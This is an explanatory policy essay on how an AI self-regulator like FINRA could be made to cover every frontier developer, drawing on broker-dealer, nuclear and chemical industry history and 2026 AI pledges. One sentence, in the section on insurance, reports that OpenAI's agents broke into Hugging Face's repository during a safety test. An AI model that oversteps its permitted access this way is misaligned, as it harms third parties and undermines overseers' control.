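# Compulsory membership in industry self-regulators, and how one could cover every AI developer

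## What an industry self-regulator is, and the proposals for one in AI

An industry self-regulator is a private, industry-funded body that writes rules for the firms in its industry and enforces them. American lawyers usually call it a self-regulatory organization, or SRO. The best-known example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Similar bodies cover futures trading, the electric grid and horse racing. In 2026 several people and companies proposed one for the developers of the most capable AI models, and the US Treasury backed a version of the idea. No such body exists yet. A self-regulator can discipline only the firms it covers, so each plan depends on which developers would have to join and what would compel them to.

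FINRA is a working example of this model, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A full rewrite of a FINRA rule goes through public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). A minor change takes effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse it. FINRA examines its members, investigates suspected breaches and imposes penalties ranging from fines to a permanent ban from the industry. A firm that objects can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, then to a federal court. Industry fees fund FINRA's budget of about $1.3 billion, which is nearly as large as the SEC's.

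Unlike a trade association with a code of conduct, a self-regulator is supervised by a government agency. The agency's powers vary by industry. The SEC can cancel, add to or delete from the rules of any self-regulator it supervises. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can order the grid's self-regulator to propose a standard on a given subject but cannot penalize it for a poor proposal, according to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026). Thomas proposes combining the two powers for AI, so that the agency could request a rule by a deadline and write its own if the response fell short. The private nondelegation doctrine in constitutional law also requires the government to approve a private body's rules before they take effect, and some courts have indicated that the agency must be able to edit them too.

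Thomas's April article describes a hypothetical case of this in AI. A developer's new model scores above a set level on a test of biological risk. The self-regulator's rules then require further safety tests before release, and if the results are poor, the developer must add safeguards or withhold the model. If the developer releases the model anyway, the self-regulator can suspend it and impose fines with the force of federal law. If the self-regulator does nothing, the supervising agency could sue.

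The main reasons to use a private body are expertise and speed. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer earns roughly $1 million a year, which is more than Congress lets civil servants earn. Thomas concedes that Congress could in theory give an ordinary agency the same freedom over pay and procedure that self-regulators have. Congress has repeatedly given self-regulators that freedom but has never given it to an agency.

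### What a firm outside the scheme can do

Safety work takes time and money. A developer that tests for longer releases its model later, loses customers, and may lose the investors whose money buys the next round of computing. Thomas offers two cases. Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee covering its new models, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". OpenAI cut the time it spent on testing before release. Both fit the argument, though Thomas takes at face value Anthropic's own explanation for dropping an expensive promise. The argument holds without that explanation, because a developer exempt from a rule that binds most others has a cost advantage.

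A firm that stays outside the self-regulator is a bigger problem in AI because the industry has so few firms. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI self-regulator might have a dozen. One broker operating outside FINRA would change little in the brokerage market, but an AI developer that didn't join could be the market leader.

A developer outside the scheme can also cause the harm that the rules exist to prevent. Thomas would confine the self-regulator to catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. If an outsider releases a model that gives such help, the care members took with their own models will not prevent the harm, and a court cannot undo it.

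If firms can leave a self-regulator, each can compare following its rules with operating without them, which gives the people who run it a reason to keep the rules mild. Expulsion is also an odd penalty in that case, because it frees the offender from the rules. By contrast, a firm barred from FINRA has to stop trading securities, because federal law does not let it carry on that business outside FINRA.

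### Joining, having to join, and being bound anyway

Firms come under a self-regulator's rules in three ways, and the AI proposals often run them together under the word "membership".

AI labs already have a voluntary industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, through which members coordinate on managing risk. As of April 2026, every major frontier lab except Elon Musk's xAI was a member, and nothing required xAI to join.

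Under compulsory membership, a firm must belong to the self-regulator to do a certain kind of business. Broker-dealers, for example, must join FINRA or leave the business. By contrast, a company that issues shares can choose among stock exchanges, each with its own rules.

Compulsory registration does not require a company to join the self-regulator. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the grid's self-regulator, keeps a register of companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage power system. Running a large power station puts a company on the register, and federal law then requires it to follow NERC's reliability standards whether or not it becomes a member.

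Compulsory membership requires some permission that the authorities can withhold from a firm that doesn't join. Compulsory registration requires an authority that can find a firm that doesn't register and penalise it. Registration can also bind a firm to the rules without giving it a vote on them, which is attractive if some of the firms are Chinese.

### Who would have to belong under the 2026 proposals

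Thomas's two articles on Lawfare, a law and national-security site, contain the most detailed plan. In the April version, Congress would create a new supervising agency and require every AI company above certain thresholds for computing, revenue or research spending to join the self-regulator. The Frontier Model Forum would take on that role, with a board seat for each member firm. Thomas revised much of this in the July version, in which members would elect the industry's governors and independent governors would outnumber them. The supervising agency would grow out of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests frontier models.

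The July article proposes binding all frontier developers but giving only some of them a vote. Foreign firms would have to comply without voting, and companies that deploy open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, would answer directly to the supervising agency. The agency would also control the coverage threshold, the measurable test of which firms are covered. Thomas argues that established firms would otherwise set it to suit themselves. A newcomer plainly structured to stay under the threshold could still be covered by designation, a decision to include a particular firm regardless of the test.

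Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, published in June 2026, proposes a self-regulator called a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. A company would automatically become a member once it had developed a frontier model. A computing threshold would determine which models count as frontier at first, until a test of dangerous capabilities could replace it. Members would publish a safety framework, hire professional auditors to check each year that they had followed it, and attest to the FARO before each major release that they had done so.

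Google cites both NERC and FINRA as precedents but does not choose between their ways of binding firms. It also cites the American Medical Association, which doctors can decline to join and still practise. Google does not say what would happen to a developer that built a frontier model and refused to take part. Thomas complained in July that the proposals generally leave out what happens when a developer contests or violates a decision.

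In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, instead proposes a standards body modelled on FINRA that would pass or fail individual models. A model would count as frontier-class if it scored high enough on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update regularly. At first, developers would voluntarily share such models for up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, frontier models would have to pass them before being deployed in the US market. The rule could apply to models from any country, open or closed, but models below the frontier would be exempt.

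Compulsion of this kind can reach a company that never joins a self-regulator, provided it wants American customers. The weak point is the change from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one. Hassabis writes that a formal requirement "could quickly follow", but he gives no date for it and no test for when the voluntary phase should end. Until then, a developer with a worrying model can decline to share it. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes this problem of access. Outside evaluators currently see models at each company's discretion, under non-disclosure agreements, one release at a time.

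Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an AI regulator similar to FINRA that would report to the SEC, and that White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. The story, also published in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relies on anonymous sources. It was unclear what tests the plan would require, who would pay, or what the SEC would do. The story gives no rule for which developers would have to belong.

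Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, instead favours a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power from its first day to block a model's release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked to the International Atomic Energy Agency as an example. Anthropic and Hassabis are not as far apart as this suggests, since the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's framework "excellent". But a government agency would differ greatly from a self-regulator in coverage, because a statute binds every firm that fits its definition, whether or not the firm agrees to join anything. The government would still have to define which firms are covered and enforce the rules.

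The main argument against an agency is that the president would control it. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president can dismiss the heads of nearly all federal agencies at will. Thomas concludes that a self-regulator would now be more independent, because the president cannot dismiss its private board. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Gadinis, 2026) starts from the same ruling but objects that the Treasury's version of a self-regulator would also report to an official whom the president can fire. Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would prefer an independent board that writes standards and outside auditors who check that each lab meets them. *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026) draws on the history of financial regulation to argue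 that self-regulators can fill a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. Thomas's point about the board seems right, but it is less reassuring because the supervising agency would have power over the self-regulator's rules and budget and would still answer to the president.

### How the federal plan stalled

The US government had been improvising its oversight of AI since the spring. In a June executive order, President Trump asked AI companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). The same month, the government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to temporarily disable its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and OpenAI made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request. Both companies called the interventions excessive. A standing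 body appealed in large part because of frustration with this case-by-case treatment.

The plan got as far as a draft executive order, which circulated inside the administration and called for a self-regulator for companies producing state-of-the-art models, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Progress had reportedly stopped by late August. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, wrote that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, despite protests from Nvidia and other companies. In mid-September President Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

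Even if the order had been signed, it might not have covered every developer. Thomas thinks compulsory membership requires a statute. Without one, the president could sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers under the Defense Production Act and make compliance a condition of federal contracts. Those steps would have covered only developers that joined willingly or wanted government business.

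Instead, Trump and six companies signed a one-page pledge at the White House on 29 September. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, by then part of SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the pledge calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding", and Amodei, who signed it, called it "a start". The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*.

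The accord has since gained some formal structure. The White House's AI task force formally adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on the first deadlines, and each company is to hire an outside safety auditor by 31 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, citing Semafor). Deadlines for control standards and board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*).

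As of early December 2026, companies join the federal accord by choice. It improves on the Frontier Model Forum as it stood in April by including xAI. It also resembles the first stage of Google's plan, in which private auditors would check each lab's procedures. Google would have the auditors report to a common body, though, while companies under the accord hire their own. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares companies that fund their own evaluators to the credit-rating agencies that were paid by the issuers of the bonds they rated, a practice that undermined public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

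### Four hard cases

All six signatories are large American companies that were willing to come to the White House. A complete scheme would also have to cover developers that are small, foreign or unwilling to take part.

A holdout is a firm that declines to join or comply with a scheme meant to cover it. xAI was a holdout from the Frontier Model Forum in April. Any signatory of the accord could become one in January without legal consequences.

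New entrants pose a timing problem because a startup may be well below the frontier one year and reach it the next. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers and security teams that certification requires, and that startups do not. Thomas answers that compliance costs are small compared with the billions it already costs to train a frontier model. That is a fair reply for firms at the frontier, but less so for a startup still raising the money to train such a model.

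Foreign labs may have no staff or assets that an American regulator can reach. On the day Bloomberg reported the Treasury plan, the Chinese startup Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that rivalled more expensive ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. A US self-regulator could not send examiners to Moonshot's offices. It could at most try to control what reaches American users.

Developers of open-weight models are even harder to regulate. Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, people who have never dealt with the developer run copies on their own machines, and some of them alter the model. A self-regulator could fine the developer or bar it from future releases, but the existing copies would keep running.

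## Deciding whether voluntary membership is enough: nuclear power, chemicals and the AI labs' own bodies

Congress would have to pass a law to make membership compulsory, and it is at an impasse over AI, according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. A designer therefore has good reason to ask whether all AI developers would join a self-regulator voluntarily. All US nuclear operators have belonged to one since it was founded in 1979. Chemical manufacturers started a comparable programme in 1988, but most firms in the industry stayed out. The two industries differed mainly in what a firm lost by not joining.

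### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A second accident could have turned the public and the government against nuclear power altogether, which threatened every utility that owned a reactor, including those that ran theirs well. By the end of the year the utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards for running plants and to check that each plant met them. INPO's inspection teams, which include engineers on loan from other utilities, visit each plant about every two years. They grade the plant and report to the company's chief executive, but INPO does not publish the grades. Every company that operates a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO, although no law requires it to.

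Shared fear explains why the utilities wanted such a body, but not why none left the work and cost to the others. The usual explanation is insurance, and it depends on several connected steps.

A federal rule, 10 CFR 50.54(w), makes it a condition of every power reactor's licence that the holder take reasonable steps to buy insurance that would pay to stabilise the reactor and decontaminate the site after an accident. The minimum is $1.06 billion per site, or whatever amount private insurers generally offer if that is less. Each year the holder must also tell the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, how much cover it has and from whom. The rule does not mention the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

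Utilities buy much of this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its policyholders. In one of the yearly filings, *Errata- Nuclear insurance Protection*, Clark (2015) sent the NRC the NEIL policy for the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors. For the year from April 2014, the plant paid a premium of $4.785 million for up to $1.5 billion of cover per accident. If NEIL's losses exceeded its funds, it could also charge the plant a "retrospective premium adjustment" of up to $47.85 million, ten times the premium. A utility in a mutual like this can end up paying for an accident at another member's plant, so it has a financial interest in how the other members run their plants.

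A plant that lost NEIL's cover would have trouble replacing it. According to the CPCU Society, an association of insurance professionals, most commercial insurers will not insure nuclear risks on their own. Either their reinsurance contracts prevent it or they have already committed their nuclear capacity to a pool, a group of insurers that share the risk. The local pool usually dictates its terms, and utilities formed mutuals such as NEIL to avoid this. The American pool is not much of a rival to NEIL in property insurance. American Nuclear Insurers, which runs the pool, lets its members reinsure some of NEIL's property risks.

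The last link, between NEIL and INPO, has the least support in the South Texas policy itself. Accounts of the industry commonly say that INPO membership is a condition of NEIL's cover and that INPO's grades affect the premium. The policy has a section on evaluations and compliance with "loss control standards", but neither its declarations, which set out the price and limits, nor its list of defined terms mentions INPO. Anyone who wants to copy the arrangement would first need NEIL's membership and underwriting rules, because the rest of the chain puts pressure on a utility to stay in INPO only if those rules tie its cover or premium to INPO.

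Even with that link in place, a utility can satisfy the federal rule without NEIL by showing the NRC that it has equivalent protection of its own. The rule also requires only "reasonable" steps to buy insurance, so a utility that NEIL had turned away could argue that nobody offered cover on acceptable terms. Losing INPO membership therefore would not shut a plant automatically, but the operator would have to explain to the NRC why the industry's own insurer had dropped it, which few managers would want to do.

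Insurance cannot explain why utilities joined INPO, though it may well have kept them from leaving. The utilities founded INPO in 1979, before NEIL began in 1980 and before the NRC first required property insurance in 1982. Fear of another accident, and of what the government might do after it, seems to have been enough to make them join.

The government's presence mattered later too. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's history of INPO, describes how INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years while its owner, the Philadelphia Electric Company, changed little. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. The company had been an INPO member throughout, which gave INPO access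 to the plant, but it yielded to INPO's criticism only after the NRC had closed the plant.

Licensing also made it simple for INPO to identify every company it had to recruit, because nobody can run a power reactor in the United States without an NRC licence. A startup could not open a reactor without the existing operators knowing about it.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. In 1988 the main trade association for American chemical companies, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada. Its codes of practice covered matters such as process safety, pollution and emergency planning. Every member had to commit to the codes, but a company that disliked them could leave the association, or never join, and go on making chemicals.

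The association estimated that its members made about 90% of the country's basic industrial chemicals, but it had fewer than 200 members in an industry of well over a thousand firms.

The best-known study of the programme, Andrew King and Michael Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Even if the sample had included every member of the association, members would have been only about one in eight of the firms. The share was probably lower, because the pollution figures came from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, which leaves out plants with fewer than ten employees.

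King and Lenox compared each plant's toxic releases with those of similar plants, so they could see who had joined as well as how members behaved. Large firms, firms with well-known names and firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong. These companies had the most to gain from a better public image, which was the main thing the programme could offer, while a small manufacturer that sold only to other manufacturers had little use for it.

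Members did not clean up faster than outsiders, and if anything they improved more slowly. King and Lenox blamed the lack of real penalties. When they wrote, the association was not known to have expelled anyone for breaking the codes. In the 2000s it began to require outside certification of its members' management systems, which made it harder to sign the codes and ignore them but did not affect firms that had never signed.

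An association can also cover most of an industry's output and still offer poor protection against accidents. In 2013 a fertilizer depot in the town of West, Texas, exploded and killed 15 people. The depot belonged to a small retailer outside Responsible Care. The association could have covered 99% of the nation's chemical production without including that retailer. The same objection applies to any claim that a voluntary AI body is good enough because its members account for most of the market.

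The association could withhold almost nothing from outsiders. A chemical company could get the raw materials, permits, insurance and customers it needed without joining. The codes did ask members to consider safety when choosing hauliers and distributors, which put some pressure on firms in the supply chain that wanted members' business, but not on rival manufacturers. Firms could also switch to another association. A separate one for smaller manufacturers had required Responsible Care of its members, but in 2005 it replaced the programme with its own.

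### The AI labs' own bodies

Leading AI companies run one voluntary body, the Frontier Model Forum, and are planning another. Six of them have also signed a pledge at the White House. The group of companies is different in each case.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, shortly after the Biden White House had secured voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, as Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* describes. The founders wanted it to use members' expertise for technical evaluations, benchmarks and industry standards, according to IAPP's *After White House announcement top tech companies form AI partnership*. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum suits companies that already want to compare safety methods. It controls nothing that a developer needs to build or sell a model, and xAI could stay out without any visible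 disadvantage.

President Trump posted the September 2026 pledge as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, while Duball calls it the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Its signatories commit to more than the Forum's members do. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A developer monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and a separate internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, so the Joint Commitment could grow into something like a self-regulator. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment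 on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes it as a path towards a self-regulatory standard.

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the agreement's chief architect. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that he circulated a draft before the White House lunch where the executives agreed to it, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia gathered support among the guests. The heads of Microsoft and Amazon, Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos, came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. The text contained no penalties or timeline.

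Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a stricter body without the government, and its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. OpenAI had confirmed the three were working on a standards body and traced the idea to Demis Hassabis's July proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). By early December there had been no report of a launch.

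李's article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, gives the fullest account of the Authority's likely scope, retelling The Information's reporting in Chinese. The Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, accredit auditors, and specify how labs should carry out the safety promises they have already made. Its planners had not decided whether it should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some of the planners doubted that it had the resources to keep up.

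The Authority's planners had also not decided who could join. The Authority would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, and the planners did not expect the first round to include Meta or many of the developers of open-source models. Those companies could come under its standards later if their models became capable enough. 李 does not explain how the Authority would make an unwilling company submit, and Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

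| | Companies taking part | Notable absences | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Founders Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; Amazon and Meta from 2024 | xAI (as of April 2026) | Operating since 2023 |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it | Meta and many open-source developers, at least from the first evaluations | No reported launch; membership rules undecided |
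| Joint Commitment | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Microsoft and Amazon | Signed in September; first deadline 31 December |

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI appear in every row. No Chinese developer appears in any row, and neither does Cohere, a Canadian developer. Cohere's chief executive accused the big American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. That accusation raises antitrust questions for any body that incumbents run.

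Meta's position suggests why the lists differ. According to 李, the White House's earlier draft order for an AI regulator stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly opposed it. Both then helped to produce the Joint Commitment, which has no regulator and no penalties. A voluntary scheme needs terms that its most reluctant member will accept. The three labs behind the Authority can aim for stricter rules because they are not waiting for Meta, but for now that leaves Meta out.

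Microsoft's absence from the Joint Commitment is harder to interpret, because the company has signed other pledges. It joined OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral in signing the Paris Call for AI Safety, which commits signatories to shutdown mechanisms. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, complained that the Call lacks teeth. Microsoft also signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments on responsible development that came out of a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December). With so many pledges available, a company can choose the ones that suit it and still truthfully say that it takes part in safety efforts.

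The Authority also lacks the compulsory second stage of Hassabis's original proposal, because only the government could impose it. According to 李, the White House told the three labs to reach agreement within the industry before it would step in further. It may therefore take up whatever they produce, but it has not committed to doing so.

### Finding something to withhold

To judge whether voluntary membership will be enough, a designer can look for an input that all firms covered by the scheme need and that someone can withhold from outsiders. The input must be hard to replace, and whoever controls it must be prepared to refuse a customer. NEIL's property insurance comes close to meeting both conditions. Reactor owners would find it hard to get such insurance elsewhere, and NEIL has good reason to turn away a plant that refuses inspection, because its members may have to pay for one another's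 accidents. The chemical association controlled no such input.

Insurance at first looks like a promising way to get AI developers to join a self-regulator, because they face growing legal risk. Lawyers filed a class action against OpenAI after its agents broke into the software repository Hugging Face during a safety test. Anthropic warns investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock market listing, Duball reports. An insurer that covered such claims could require its customers to join, or charge them less if they did.

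But no federal law requires AI developers to carry insurance, and the largest could manage without it. According to Basu, OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion in private funding in September, 20 times the most that NEIL would have paid for an accident at South Texas. Congress could copy the nuclear rule and make insurance compulsory. That rule also lets companies show equivalent protection instead, which the richest labs would do with their own money and so never deal with the insurer. Congress would have to leave out that option to put pressure on them to join. A law that required every frontier developer to buy cover from an insurer that accepts only members would in effect make membership compulsory, and the insurer would enforce it.

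An AI mutual would also be a weaker business than NEIL. Much of NEIL's insurance covers damage to a plant at a known site, and its policy caps the payout for each accident. The worst AI accidents would injure outsiders, possibly millions of them, and nobody has a good way to estimate the cost. The Price-Anderson Act is a closer nuclear precedent. It requires reactor operators to carry liability cover and to contribute after a large accident at any operator's plant. That spreads the bill over dozens of reactors, whereas an AI mutual might have only a dozen or so members to share it. A weakness common to several of their models could also produce claims against many of them at once.

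Audits are another possible input. Each signatory of the Joint Commitment is to hire an outside safety auditor, and the planned Authority would accredit auditors. If the White House task force accepted audits only from accredited firms, and the Authority let those firms work only for developers that followed its rules, all six signatories would have to follow those rules. This would bring in Meta and xAI, but only while they stayed in a pledge that they can leave freely. Microsoft and Amazon never signed, so they would not need an audit.

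Nobody can train a frontier model without computing power, so no statute has to create the need for it. But the companies that control the supply have shown little interest in policing their customers. Nvidia, whose chips most developers use, signed the Joint Commitment after its chief executive had opposed a regulator, and two of the biggest cloud providers, Microsoft and Amazon, did not sign it. Unless such suppliers agree to turn away developers that refuse to join, or the government makes them do so, a voluntary AI body will cover only the developers that want to belong.

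## Making membership a condition of doing business: US broker-dealers from 1938 to today

Securities dealers in the 1930s did much of their trade with one another, at prices they could withhold from outsiders. In 1938 Congress authorised a self-regulator that firms did not have to join, but those that stayed out lost access to those prices. About four in five firms eventually joined. Congress made membership compulsory in 1983, but an exemption left some of the market's busiest traders outside for another 40 years.

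### A discount for members

Stock exchanges had long disciplined their own members, but much trading took place "over the counter", between dealers who bought and sold by telephone and telegraph. Eicher (1938) reported to the House in *Regulation of Over-the-Counter Markets* that the SEC had 6,766 firms registered for this business, while the New York Stock Exchange had only 1,375 members. Some of the dealers were dishonest. The SEC had recently sent a few lawyers and accountants to follow up complaints in Cleveland, Detroit and the Pacific Northwest, and within months courts had convicted 13 people and 16 more were under indictment.

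Eicher's committee saw two ways to police such a market. The SEC could open many more branches, hire heavily and write detailed rules of conduct, or associations of dealers could do most of the policing under SEC supervision. The committee preferred the associations because they would need less public money and could act against practices that were unfair to customers but not clearly illegal.

Congress adopted the plan in *Public, No. 719* (1938), usually called the Maloney Act after its sponsor, Senator Francis Maloney. To register with the SEC, an association of dealers needed rules that opened membership to almost any over-the-counter dealer without a serious disciplinary record, gave members a fair say in running it, shared its costs fairly and provided for punishing members that broke the rules. The SEC could reduce a penalty it found excessive or order the association to admit a firm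 it had wrongly turned away. But the act did not require associations to register or dealers to join them.

To get dealers to join, Congress let an association forbid its members to give non-members better terms than they gave the public. Dealers normally sold to one another below the retail price, and the buyer kept the difference when it resold to a customer. A dealer that could not get this discount had to charge its customers more than its competitors did or earn nothing on the sale. Even a small discount gave members a margin that non-members lacked. When the Public Service Company of Indiana sold $30 million of bonds in 1939, members of the new association got a discount of a quarter of 1%, or $2.50 on a $1,000 bond, according to *The NASD* (McGowan, 1974).

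Eicher called the loss of these terms "economic sanctions" and argued that such sanctions would make discipline effective. A member that defied the association could lose its membership, and with it the prices it needed to compete.

An existing industry body, the Investment Bankers Conference, registered under the Maloney Act in August 1939 and became the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), FINRA's predecessor. NASD adopted the rule against discounts for non-members, and its members also kept non-members out of their underwriting groups, which buy a new issue of securities and distribute it to investors. Dealers could have set up a competing association, but NASD was the only one to register under the Act until 2001, when a futures-industry body registered for a limited purpose (SEC Historical Society, *The Institution of Experience*).

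A group that can cut off outsiders may also use that power to keep prices up. The Act therefore barred associations from fixing minimum profits, commissions or discounts, and left each member to decide what discount to give another. NASD soon exceeded its powers by punishing some dealers who cut the price of the Indiana bonds. The bonds took 103 days to sell, when similar issues took 11 on average, and many dealers broke their contracts by selling below the agreed price. The SEC set the penalties aside because nothing in the Act let NASD discipline members for breaking an agreement to maintain prices.

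In 1962 about 4,750 of the 5,785 broker-dealers registered with the SEC belonged to NASD, far better coverage than the chemical industry's voluntary programme later achieved. But losing discounts put little pressure on a firm that did not need other dealers. For example, some insurance companies owned brokers that sold shares in investment funds, and a broker selling its parent's fund could manage without a discount from anyone else.

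### Direct regulation for firms that stayed out

Before 1964, a dealer that belonged to neither NASD nor an exchange only had to register with the SEC. It did not have to meet the standards of competence, experience and capital that self-regulators set for their members (Shea, 1965, *Federal Securities Regulation*). Meanwhile, over-the-counter sales of company shares rose from $4.9 billion in 1949 to $38.9 billion in 1961. Congress asked the SEC for a study of the securities markets, and in 1963 the study recommended making every registered broker-dealer join an association.

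The SEC took the recommendation to Congress, and the Senate's bill included it. Some mutual-fund dealers objected that their competitors would regulate them. Brokers linked to insurance companies thought that traditional brokerage firms dominated NASD and would not understand their business. In *The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964*, a speech given two months after the law passed, SEC commissioner Owens (1964) said that compulsory membership had met "mixed reactions" and that Congress had decided against it.

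Under the *Securities Acts Amendments of 1964*, a firm could stay out of NASD and accept direct regulation by the SEC instead. This arrangement became known as SECO, for "SEC only". Employees of SECO firms had to pass examinations comparable to NASD's, and the firms paid yearly fees towards the cost of regulating them. NASD ran the examinations for the SEC, including 2,567 in 1973.

Owens expected the rules for the two groups to be comparable but not identical, since Congress had not meant the SEC to copy every NASD decision. The SEC formed a special staff group to write the rules and sent a questionnaire to every registered broker-dealer outside NASD. It knew who these firms were only because they already had to register.

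Most firms still had good reason to prefer NASD, because SECO firms got neither members' discounts nor a place in members' underwriting groups. McGowan reports that the number of SECO firms fell from 455 in 1969 to 276 in mid-1973, when NASD had more than 3,600 members. About a quarter of the SECO firms did general securities business, and 16% were exchange members. Smaller groups sold mutual funds or variable annuities, which are insurance products whose value depends on investments.

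Expulsion was also less serious because firms had a choice of regulator. NASD expelled 61 firms in 1973, but expulsion did not by itself cancel a firm's SEC registration. An expelled firm lost its discounts and much of its reputation, but it could in principle carry on as a SECO firm unless the SEC also acted against it.

### Why Congress ended the choice

SECO's decline did not last. By 1983 SEC staff were directly supervising about 600 firms (SEC 1984). In March 1983 the SEC's chairman, Shad, told the Senate that 12% of eligible broker-dealers had chosen SECO, and asked Congress to close the programme (Shad 1983).

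Shad cited a management study that found SECO duplicated NASD's work and took staff away from more important problems. The study also predicted that the SEC would have to spend even more for the two groups of firms to face equal regulation. Shad gave no dollar figure, but the SEC was short of people, and its staff shrank by 3% between fiscal 1981 and fiscal 1983.

Another reason, which Shad considered "even more compelling," was that self-regulators set ethical standards better than the SEC could and could oversee some conduct more efficiently. This claim is harder to test, and it came from an agency that was asking to give up some of its own work. The argument about duplication is stronger, because whenever NASD tightened a rule, the SEC had to follow or leave dealers a reason to switch to the less strict regulator. The SEC also had to keep its own examiners for SECO firms, however few there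 were.

By 1983 the resistance of 1964 had faded. Shad said that NASD now included most of the insurance companies in the business, and that they no longer thought membership threatened their survival. NASD had also made it easier for SECO firms to join voluntarily by charging them no initial membership fee, requiring less paperwork and, in most cases, waiving the qualifying examinations. The largest SECO firms had already decided to move, which Shad expected to cut the number of people in the programme from about 18,000 to 3,000, or about five at each of some 600 firms. Compulsion therefore fell mostly on very small businesses, since the largest had chosen to join.

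The House passed the bill on 17 May 1983 and the Senate eight days later, which suggests little organised opposition. It became *Public Law 98-38* (1983) in June and took effect six months later.

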